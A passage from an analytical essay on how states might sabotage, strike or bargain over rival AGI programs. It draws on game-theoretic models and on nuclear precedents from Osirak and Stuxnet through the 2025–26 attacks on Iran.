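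*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops the protective approach for the United States. It recommends making the country's AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster when AGI arrives, whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it. Mazarr, who favours a similar policy, lists concealing, dispersing, actively defending and hardening facilities, and keeping spare capacity, as protective measures. A rival of the leading state could take all of these measures too.

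Suppose a rival AI program needs 24 more months of work. The leading state sabotages it every six months, and each attack destroys four months of progress. The program makes a net gain of two months in every six, so it will take six years to finish, and the leading state will make about 12 attacks.

If better protection and spare equipment reduce the damage to two months per attack, the program will finish in three years. To restore the six-year delay, the leading state has to attack every three months, or about 24 times instead of 12. If each attack has a 1% chance of starting a war, the chance of war over the six years rises from 11% to 21%. The later attacks may also be harder, because the attacker will probably have used its best opportunities already.

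Hendrycks and Khoja argue that defending AI projects against every kind of attack would take so much time and money that a state might fall behind. A leading state might welcome that delay in a rival. But spending on protection also makes later attacks less effective, and dispersed and concealed facilities are harder to watch.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival that hardens its AI project against attack while rejecting inspections shows hostile intentions, whereas Mazarr thinks protection makes war less likely. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes the foundation of the system. Hardening alone is poor evidence of aggression, because frightened and aggressive governments would both want it. But the nuclear comparison only partly supports Mazarr, because a protected AI program, unlike a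 missile in a silo, keeps improving. Protecting it may make an immediate attack pointless while giving the other side more to fear later.

### Limited attacks as an alternative to war

A sabotage campaign may prevent a war even if it never stops the rival's program. The political scientist Peter Schram calls repeated low-level attacks on a rising rival "hassling." In his model, hassling works much as sanctions do in McCormack and Pascoe's, by slowing the rival's growth enough that the declining state prefers an uneasy peace to war. Hassling is wasteful for both sides, but less so than a war.

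In the earlier example of sanctions, the leading state expected 130 from attacking now and only 110 from waiting. Suppose hassling costs it 5. Waiting becomes the better choice if hassling keeps its chance of winning a later war above 45%. Hassling that raises the chance from 20% to only 30% would waste money without preventing the war.

The power shift must also be large enough to cause a war if nobody interferes, since otherwise the leading state can safely wait. And the rival must prefer enduring the attacks to fighting back. It will fight if the attacks do too much damage, as it would under very harsh sanctions.

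The containment of Iraq, with its occasional limited strikes, had some of these features. An AI program could be harder to contain this way. Hassling suits a rival that grows steadily, because each attack can offset a known amount of growth. If AI progress comes in sudden jumps, a campaign may seem to be working until the rival makes a breakthrough at a site that nobody attacked. China would also be much better able than Iraq was to stop tolerating the attacks.

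### What an attacker risks

Escalation is the most serious risk. An attack on a data centre would damage civilian industry and perhaps military systems, so the target might think it was under a much broader attack than intended. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that before attacking an American project. A leading state faces the same problem when its rival has nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, so the leading state could not count on escaping retaliation.

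The victim can also retaliate in kind. American companies hold far more AI computing power than Chinese ones, and if Washington attacked Chinese data centres, it would weaken the expectation that states won't attack each other's data centres, which protects its own. Sabotage might still preserve the leading state's advantage. If the rival is two years behind and attacks slow both programs to a third of their normal speed, the rival will need six years to reach the leader's current position. But the leading state would lose two-thirds of the progress it would otherwise have made in that time, along with any medical and economic benefits from that progress.

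Covert attacks make retaliation less likely by hiding who was responsible, and Mueller regards attribution as a serious problem for any state trying to deter sabotage. But secrecy has a disadvantage for the attacker, because a government that thinks its equipment failed will repair it and carry on without learning that it has crossed a red line. The government might also blame the wrong country. Delaney notes that Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has less hope of competing.

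Each operation can also reduce the attacker's access to information. If investigators find out how saboteurs got in, they can close that route, and the attacker may lose a source it was using to follow the program. It then has less information for choosing the next target or telling whether the program has stopped. Delaney adds that very strong cybersecurity would remove the milder forms of sabotage and leave a worried state with more violent ones. Discovered operations could therefore lead both sides to escalate.

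Attacks would also harm bystanders. Hospitals, banks and foreign customers may rely on the same data centres as an AI project, and an attack on the electricity supply would affect everyone connected to it. Delaney suggests that states which accept MAIM should build AI data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But a state at risk of attack may think that keeping its data centres near a city protects them. Most alarms about hidden programs would probably be false, so some attacks would hit sites that had broken no rule.

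### How likely preventive war is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) identifies political variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies them to AGI in three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from gaining one.

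On Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, the leading state is more likely to attack than the state that is behind, although the literature on MAIM focuses mostly on attacks by the latter. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a stronger opponent over an advantage that may never materialise. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, has a position to lose, and may expect fewer losses from an attack because of its military advantage.

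In the usual MAIM scenario, in which the United States leads, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he estimates a 60% chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that several uncertain steps must all occur for mutual threats to restrain a leading state. Even then, he says, the arrangement would last only if each side could verify that the other was not secretly breaking out of it.

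Mazarr would avoid the threats. He suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs, while each improves its intelligence gathering, keeps up in AI development and prepares its society for accidents and misuse. He concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. Such a commitment would also bar a leading state from using force to suppress its rival's program.

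### When both states prefer sabotage

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to explain how the United States and China could end up sabotaging each other even though both would do better by cooperating. He begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. The payoffs are illustrative, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

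| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from restraint. Sabotage is better for the United States in both cases, and China faces the same choice. They both sabotage and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Mutual sabotage is an equilibrium in game theory because neither country can improve its result by changing course alone.

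Playing the game repeatedly often makes cooperation easier, because each player can punish the other in the next round. With these numbers, the players can sustain restraint if both think there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round. But in Root's models, repetition makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. A plausible explanation is that a decisive breakthrough would end the game, so a government that expects to win outright has little reason to fear later punishment.

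Root's final model adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems that pursue unintended aims. These shared dangers can make cooperation on nonproliferation possible. Suppose each state that chooses sabotage also develops AI more recklessly, adding an expected loss of 1.5 to both countries. If the rival holds back, sabotage now yields 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from restraint. If the rival sabotages, restraint yields −1.5 and sabotage yields −2. Both states therefore now prefer restraint whatever the other does.

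The result depends on how large the shared danger is relative to the prize. If a wonder weapon raised the payoff for sabotaging a restrained rival from 4 to 6, the shared loss would have to exceed 3 for mutual restraint to hold. The two governments must also agree that the danger is real. If China thought the expected loss was only 0.5, it would choose sabotage whatever the United States did. Persuading China that the loss was larger could then help the United States more than improving its own ability to sabotage.

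## What happened when nuclear programs were attacked or bargained over

Governments have little experience of attacking AI programs or bargaining over them, but they have a long record of doing both with nuclear programs. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when one state struck another's nuclear facilities. Other programs ended through negotiation. Iran's program has undergone sabotage, an agreement, the collapse of that agreement and two rounds of bombing, so both policies can be compared within one country.

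### Osirak and the program that followed

In the 1970s France sold Iraq a research reactor called Osirak, which stood at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, and on 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started up. Israel lost no planes. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid unanimously but imposed no sanctions.

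In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack on Osirak led Iraq to start a covert nuclear weapons program, which it did not have before. The attack also forced Iraq to take a slower and technically harder route to a bomb. The new program was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to having a nuclear weapon.

According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed Iraq to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, and by 1987 his scientists had begun work on the weapon itself. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, described a larger increase, from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Others who knew the program have questioned much of his testimony, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but the growth was large.

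Defenders of the raid can accept most of this and still argue that it worked, because Israel wanted time and Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, thanked the former head of Israel's air force for making his job easier.

How long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Osirak would have produced. Critics say the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium for a weapon, and that its suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel if they had caught Iraq misusing it. If they are right, Israel destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to yield a bomb soon, and gave Saddam a stronger reason to want one. Otherwise, having to take the slower route may have delayed Iraq by several years.

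The raid alone also did not keep Iraq from getting a bomb. The Modern War Institute notes that the covert program might have succeeded if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and given a coalition cause to bomb Tuwaitha again in 1991. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. The raid itself required very little from Israel. Much of the later burden of keeping Iraq from nuclear weapons fell on the United States and its allies, who fought the 1991 war and then contained the country for twelve years.

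A second Israeli raid had more lasting results. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building near Deir ez-Zor with North Korean help. Syria cleared the site and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, most likely because it had relied on foreign designers and had few nuclear specialists of its own, whereas Iraq had trained scientists and oil money. The effects of an attack seem to last longer when the target lacks the knowledge to rebuild on its own.

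The Begin doctrine, named after the prime minister who ordered the 1981 raid, is Israel's policy of using force to stop hostile states in the region from acquiring nuclear weapons. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, lists reasons for caution even when a strike is feasible. The enemy might respond with missiles or all-out war, and other countries might impose sanctions. With time, the hostile regime might also change, or the great powers might persuade it to disarm, as they did with Libya. Waiting preserves h, the yearly chance in the earlier formula that the need for suppression ends by itself. A strike that hardens the target's resolve lowers h.

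### Which programs states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled data on every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. They count only force that a government authorized in order to delay a nuclear weapons program. The period includes Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran's unsuccessful 1980 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, Iraq's repeated bombing of Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station, and American attacks on Iraq in the 1990s.

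States were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously consider it, when they had fought the other state before, when that state was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policies diverged widely. Possible retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they see a particular country's bomb as a serious threat. Another team later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same coefficient for earlier violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The association is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but rerunning the code does not test whether the model is right.

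As with the chip controls, it is harder to measure how long attacks delay a program than to count them. Iraqi raids explain only part of the delay at Bushehr, which began supplying electricity in 2011, more than twenty years after the last raid. Its German builders had left after the 1979 revolution, and finding a new supplier took years. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal *International Security*, concludes that precise attacks may halt a program temporarily but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, especially when the target already has advanced nuclear skills.

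Iran had such skills by the time anyone attacked its enrichment plants.

### Stuxnet

Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Enrichment removes the others, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Uranium enriched to 3.67%, which suits a power station, still has about 27 atoms in total for each atom of uranium-235. At 60% the total is fewer than two, and at 90%, the usual level for weapons, it is just over one. A country that has reached 60% has therefore done nearly all the enrichment needed for a weapon.

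Iran began enriching uranium at a plant in Natanz in 2006. Over the next few years the Stuxnet worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, got into the plant's control systems. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings so that they would suspect faulty parts. Between mid-2009 and early 2010, the number of centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz fell from about 4,900 to about 3,800. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm had destroyed about 1,000.

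David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials believed the Stuxnet cyberattack had set back Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued a year later that it had done much less damage. Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the months when the worm was supposed to be reducing it, and discovering the worm may have helped Iran find weaknesses in its plant.

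The two views rest on different measures. A thousand broken machines was a large share of those then running, but Iran had spares, and the remaining machines kept enriching uranium. The higher estimate depends on Iran otherwise expanding quickly, which is plausible but cannot be checked. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, so if the worm did delay the program by two years, Iran had recovered within a few more.

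### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, of which it could use 5,060 to enrich uranium. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and it shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia. It also poured concrete into the core of an unfinished reactor that could have produced plutonium.

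American officials measured the effect by *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to. They estimated that it rose from two or three months to at least a year. Breakout time indicates how long other governments would have to respond if a country started, but it doesn't predict when the country will have a bomb, because the country may never start.

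The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, put the extra cost of verifying the agreement at €9.2 million a year. In return for Iran's commitments, the United States and its partners lifted sanctions connected with the nuclear program. Jack Lew, the American Treasury secretary, said this would give Iran access to roughly $50 billion of its own money frozen abroad.

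Critics objected that Iran could spend this money on armed groups in the region, and that the agreement did not cover its missiles. They also disliked the expiry dates. The main limits on centrifuges would last ten years and the limits on enrichment and the stockpile would last fifteen, after which Iran could legally build a much larger program. Supporters answered that the inspections would last longer than the limits, and that any plausible bombing campaign would delay the program by less than a decade.

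### Withdrawal and escalation

Iran was keeping to the limits, according to the IAEA, when Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. He restored the sanctions, hoping to force Iran into a stricter deal. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year, then began to exceed them step by step.

Sabotage also resumed. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a workshop for assembling centrifuges at Natanz, and in November attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western governments regarded as the founder of Iran's weapons work. Iran blamed Israel. Days after the killing, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%. When another explosion struck Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced within days that it would enrich to 60%, even closer to weapons grade. The sabotage was not its only motive, because Iran also wanted leverage in talks on reviving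 the agreement.

Those talks failed. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which the IAEA thinks would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a twelve-day war. The United States joined on 22 June, when it struck the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Together, the Israeli and American attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating.

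American intelligence agencies estimated before the war that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year, according to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The strikes therefore added three to nine months. These estimates cover building the whole bomb. Under the agreement, Iran would have needed at least a year just to produce the uranium for one, which is what breakout time measures.

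The bombing did not eliminate the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA believes that about half of the uranium enriched to 60% was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it cannot confirm this. Ynetnews suggests that slowing the program much further may require destroying or removing that stockpile. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the administration was considering ground raids to seize it. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran itself had shipped most of its enriched uranium out of the country.

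The strikes also ended most inspections. Until June 2025 the IAEA had inspected Iranian facilities almost every day, even though the agreement had largely collapsed, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran then suspended cooperation. That autumn it let inspectors into some undamaged sites, including Bushehr and a research reactor in Tehran, but not into the bombed ones. European governments responded by restoring UN sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025).

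A strike on a nuclear program can lengthen the time needed to build a bomb and still shorten other governments' warning time, which is the time they have left to act once they notice that a breakout has begun. Suppose, using invented figures, that before a strike a bomb would take five months and inspectors would notice the attempt after one. Other governments would have four months to act. If after the strike a bomb would take ten months, but intelligence agencies working without inspectors would need eight to notice, other governments would have two.

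### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran cut off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire followed in April.

After two months of war, American intelligence agencies still thought Iran was nine months to a year from a bomb. Most of the attacks had targeted conventional forces and only some had targeted nuclear sites, so this is weaker evidence against bombing than it seems.

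In June the two governments agreed on a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them (Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026)). The deal soon collapsed in a dispute over the strait. In July, with American strikes continuing, intelligence analysts judged that force was unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position and that the two countries were stuck in an "indefinite limbo between peace and war" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026)).

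The limbo lasted through the autumn. The US Navy blockaded Iran's ports and escorted tankers through the strait, where Iran said several ships had hit mines. Qatar and Pakistan tried to restart talks, but The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that the two sides were still far apart on 1 December. According to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, Iran wanted an end to the blockade, sanctions relief, the release of its frozen assets and a formal declaration that the war was over. Also on 1 December, Trump told reporters that the United States no longer needed any agreement, according to the Russian news agency Prime.

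Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of Iran's damaged facilities since June 2025 (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). Supporters of the strikes can point to this as a substantial result after sixteen months, and it is better than one would expect from a simple reading of Osirak.

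Outsiders can target or monitor only the nuclear sites they know about. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the 2025 war. The agency has never inspected it and does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Iraq also left its bombed reactor in ruins and pursued a covert program elsewhere.

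By September, Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike another site, a tunnel complex known as Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). In late November he said it would certainly be the next target if he attacked again, but added that the United States had seen no real activity there (Sky News Arabia).

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its obligations, the first such referral in twenty years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited only Bushehr that month. By November the agency could not account for the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or another 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels.

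Iran says that normal inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities, and it has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. Iran has an obvious interest in saying so, but its fear is hard to dismiss, because an inspector's report on the uranium's location would also help someone planning to bomb it. The risk that inspectors learn too much, which Coe and Vaynman identify as an obstacle to arms control, becomes a much larger obstacle once the inspected state has been attacked. Washington has meanwhile offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

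### What the war has cost

The Pentagon put the cost of the 2026 war at $48.3 billion up to 13 November, including operations and the replacement of weapons and equipment but not damage to American bases. The blockade alone costs about $32.5 million a day, a figure the acting navy secretary confirmed to Congress (The Korea Times' *Iran war costs surpass $48 bil. as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026)). At that rate it would cost almost $12 billion a year, close to what the United States once spent containing Iraq, without adjusting for inflation. One day of the blockade costs about as much as three years of the IAEA's extra inspections under the 2015 agreement.

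Independent estimates of the cost of repairing the damaged bases range from $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *US Iran war costs reach $48.3B, excluding damaged base repairs*. By October the official American toll was 21 service members dead and 865 wounded, though some of the deaths were unconnected to the fighting (The Vanguard USA's *Iran war cost reaches $47.1 billion, CENTCOM estimate shows* (2026)). Americans also paid over $40 billion more for fuel, by one estimate cited in Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Direct, Indirect Taxpayer Costs of the Iran War*. The Congressional Budget Office expects the war to add half a percentage point to inflation in early 2027 (Mint's *‘Iran war costs US $45.1 billion’, surpassing Pentagon’s $38 billion estimate* (2026)).

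The war has also weakened the United States against other opponents. The CBO estimates that American forces have used up to two-thirds of their missile-defence interceptors since June 2025, and that replacing them would take at least five years. It warned that the shortage could be especially serious in a war with China over Taiwan, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Iran war has cost on average $246 million per day* (2026). A leading state that uses force against a weaker program may then be less able to deter a stronger one.

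| Phase | Known costs | Effect on the program | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Budget secret | About 1,000 centrifuges lost; estimated delay from almost nothing to two years | Iran replaced the machines and had 19,000 by 2013 |
| Agreement in force, 2016–18 | €9.2 million a year for extra inspections, plus sanctions relief | Breakout time up from 2–3 months to at least 12 | The United States withdrew; Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |
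| Renewed sanctions and sabotage, 2018–25 | Enforcement of sanctions; loss of the agreement's limits | Breakout time down to 1–2 weeks by 2024 | Iran accumulated 440.9 kg of 60% uranium |
| Strikes of June 2025 | A short war, many interceptors and most inspections | Time to build a bomb up from 3–6 months to 9–12 | No repairs seen at damaged sites; stockpile unaccounted for |
| War of 2026 | $48.3 billion by 13 November, plus $5–15 billion in base repairs | No change in the estimate by May | Blockade and deadlock in December |

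### Weighing the two policies in Iran

The agreement looks far cheaper in the table, partly because the rows cover different things. The inspectors' budget leaves out what the United States gave up in sanctions relief and what it kept spending on intelligence and Persian Gulf forces in case Iran cheated. The cost of the 2026 war includes fighting over shipping and Iran's conventional forces. American leaders stressed stopping an Iranian bomb, but that was only part of the war's purpose.

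Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret because attackers may choose the hardest cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states tend to attack programs that belong to old enemies with autocratic governments, and such governments may be especially determined to get a bomb. If attacked programs recover more often than negotiated ones, that determination may be the reason. Following Iran alone avoids comparing a determined government with a half-hearted one, but it does not remove every difference. Iranian engineers knew far more in 2025 than in 2009, and a method that delayed a young program by two years might delay a mature one by six months.

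Suppression also helped produce the agreement. Before serious negotiations began, the European Union had banned imports of Iranian oil, and American sanctions had cut Iran's sales elsewhere. Iran still greatly expanded enrichment under sanctions, and the talks advanced only after the United States made a settlement possible by accepting that Iran could keep some enrichment. Many supporters of pressure conclude that Iran would have conceded little without the sanctions. They probably did make a settlement more valuable to Iran, so some of their cost should be counted as part of the cost of securing Iran's consent.

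The risk of collapse also matters. The agreement took effect in January 2016, and the United States withdrew 28 months later. One case cannot establish a rate, but if agreements of this kind lasted that long on average, their yearly chance of collapse would be about 43%. In the earlier example, if suppression cost a quarter more after a collapse, such an agreement would cost about 2,400, compared with 2,000 for suppression from the outset.

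Two features of the Iranian case weaken that objection. First, when the United States withdrew, Iran had a third as many installed centrifuges as before the agreement and a small fraction of the uranium. Suppression should therefore have been easier for a time than in 2015, and in the example an agreement that leaves the later cost of suppression unchanged is still slightly cheaper even at 43%. Iran's program became more dangerous than before the agreement only after several years without the limits. Second, the leading state ended the agreement itself and could have kept the chance of collapse lower by staying in, although some American critics would say that the expiry dates only postponed the problem.

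The American withdrawal may also have led Iran to demand more in any future agreement. It saw an American president abandon a deal that Iran was keeping, and it has twice been attacked during negotiations, so it has less reason than in 2015 to trust a promise to leave it alone in return for its uranium.

### How an AI program differs

If Iran sends a kilogram of enriched uranium to Russia, it has a kilogram less, and an inspector can verify the transfer by weight. A trained AI model, however, is a file that its owner can copy and store in several places. Destroying the data centre where engineers trained it might not destroy the model, and surrendering a copy cannot prove that no others remain. Strikes and agreements are therefore both less effective once a model exists, and both would have to focus on the chips, which are physical objects that an owner cannot duplicate.

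Inspectors can also measure how far uranium is from weapons grade. Iran's Bushehr power plant runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, so Iran could give up enrichment and still have nuclear electricity. Advanced AI has no comparable gap between civilian and military levels. The same model might design medicines and cyberattacks, and a state that closed its largest data centres would lose a source of income as well as a possible weapon. It would presumably want much more in return than Iran did, unless the leading state could supply the civilian benefits.

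Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their facilities were bombed, but China, the main rival of the United States in AI, has them. Even without nuclear weapons, Iran damaged hundreds of buildings on American bases and disrupted the world's oil supply. Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that attackers accept the risk of retaliation is based mainly on targets that could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so it is a poor guide to how a leading state would treat China's data centres.

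In 1969, while the Soviet Union and China were fighting along their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. This is one of the few cases of a state considering an attack on a program that already had the bomb. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and China only a few. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow was serious or wanted to frighten Beijing. The Soviet Union did not strike, and that October the two governments opened talks on the border.

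## What an agreement costs the leading state

A leading state that wants an agreement has to offer the rival something, check that the rival complies, usually accept limits on its own AI, and persuade the rival that it will keep its own promises. These requirements affect one another. A rival that fears inspectors will want more in return for admitting them, and one that distrusts the leading state will give its promises less weight.

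### Paying a state not to build

The political scientist William Spaniel argues in *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019) that a government given concessions in return for not building nuclear weapons may have no reason to build them anyway. Governments want nuclear weapons partly because other states will then concede more to them. If a rival concedes nearly as much beforehand, the weapons would bring little extra, and the government would still have to pay for them. The rival also has a reason to keep conceding, because the government could start building as soon as the concessions stopped.

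Suppose an advanced AI system would cost the rival 30 to build and would win it concessions worth 10 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, 10 a year forever is worth 200 today. If the leading state pays the rival 9 a year for as long as it doesn't build, building would gain the rival only 1 more a year, worth 20, which is less than the 30 it would spend. If the leading state pays 8, building gains 2 a year, worth 40, and the rival builds. The lowest payment that works is 8.5 a year, worth 170. A single payment of 170 at signing would fail because the rival could keep it and still build the system.

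This example assumes that the program is certain to succeed and that nobody interferes with it. Otherwise the smallest offer the rival should accept is

**value of success × chance of success − building costs − expected losses from suppression**

The figures below are invented. If export controls and sabotage reduce the chance of success to 50%, and the rival expects to lose another 20 to sanctions and damage, the minimum offer is 100 − 30 − 20, or 50.

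| Situation | Value of success | Chance of success | Building costs | Losses from suppression | Minimum offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 200 | 100% | 30 | 0 | 170 |
| Moderate suppression | 200 | 50% | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| More effective suppression | 200 | 30% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Suppression that makes the rival want the system more | 300 | 50% | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Moderate suppression, with cheaper building | 200 | 50% | 3 | 20 | 77 |

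The threat of suppression therefore reduces the payment needed to secure the rival's consent. If the rival's chance of success fell below 25%, it would do better to stop even without payment.

However, the leading state has to pay for that threat. Reducing the rival's chance of success from 50% to 30% saves 40 in payments, so the stronger threat is worthwhile only if it costs less than 40 to maintain. If the leading state later lets the threat lapse, a rival that accepted a payment of 50 could expect 170 from building, and it will demand more or leave. An agreement made cheap by a threat is therefore more likely to collapse, and under the earlier break-even formula that added risk can cancel the saving. The agreement also fails the test of consent proposed at the outset, because the rival would have been better off if the leading state had left it alone.

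Suppression can also raise the price of an agreement. If an attack convinces a government that it needs the weapon for its own safety, as Israel's raid on Osirak seems to have convinced Saddam Hussein, that government values success more. In the table, an increase in this value from 200 to 300 doubles the minimum offer. The price also rises as developers learn to train a given system with less compute, because a rival then needs a larger payment to forgo it and more governments can plausibly threaten to build one. Some governments might start a program mainly to be paid for stopping.

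The most the leading state should pay for an agreement depends on what it would lose without one. If a successful rival program would cost it 300, and moderate suppression would cost 40 but leave the rival a 50% chance of success, the leading state expects to lose 190. Any payment between 50 and 190 leaves both governments better off. The other costs of an agreement have to fit within that range.

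Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe argue in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018) that whether governments reach a deal to stop a nuclear weapons program depends on how close the program is to success. A program that looks ten years from a bomb may fail on its own, so other states have little reason to pay to stop it, and few would believe a threat to go to war over it. Payment and threats both become more plausible as the program advances. In October 1994 the United States promised North Korea two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in return for a freeze on its plutonium program. A few months earlier, American officials had considered bombing North Korea's existing reactor.

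Waiting is riskier with AI, because nobody knows how to tell when a program is close. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, gives another reason to act early. Once a developer has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, inspectors would have to control the use of existing systems as well as the training of new ones.

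### Sharing the benefits of AI

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it has clearly won the race to superintelligence. The adversaries would accept a nonproliferation regime, and the United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar exchange in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority while offering AI's benefits to more and more countries, until even the coalition's adversaries preferred receiving those benefits to competing.

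Letting another country use a trained AI model could be unusually cheap for the leading state, since it costs little more than the computing power to run the model. The other country may gain new medicines and better industrial software, and the leading state could withdraw access if that country broke the agreement. But a government whose hospitals and factories relied on foreign AI would have to trust the supplier not to use its power to withdraw access for other purposes.

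Sharing can also help a rival program. Amodei compares his proposal with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's plan to spread civilian nuclear technology. Under that plan, the United States supplied heavy water for a Canadian-designed research reactor in India. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Similarly, an AI developer could train its own model on the answers of a shared one.

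Aschenbrenner's offer could be small partly because it would come so late, when a rival that cannot catch up would accept little in return for stopping. But on Spaniel's reasoning, the leading state keeps its promise because the rival could start again. A rival that no longer has a realistic way to build the system cannot use that threat to enforce the promise.

### What inspectors might reveal

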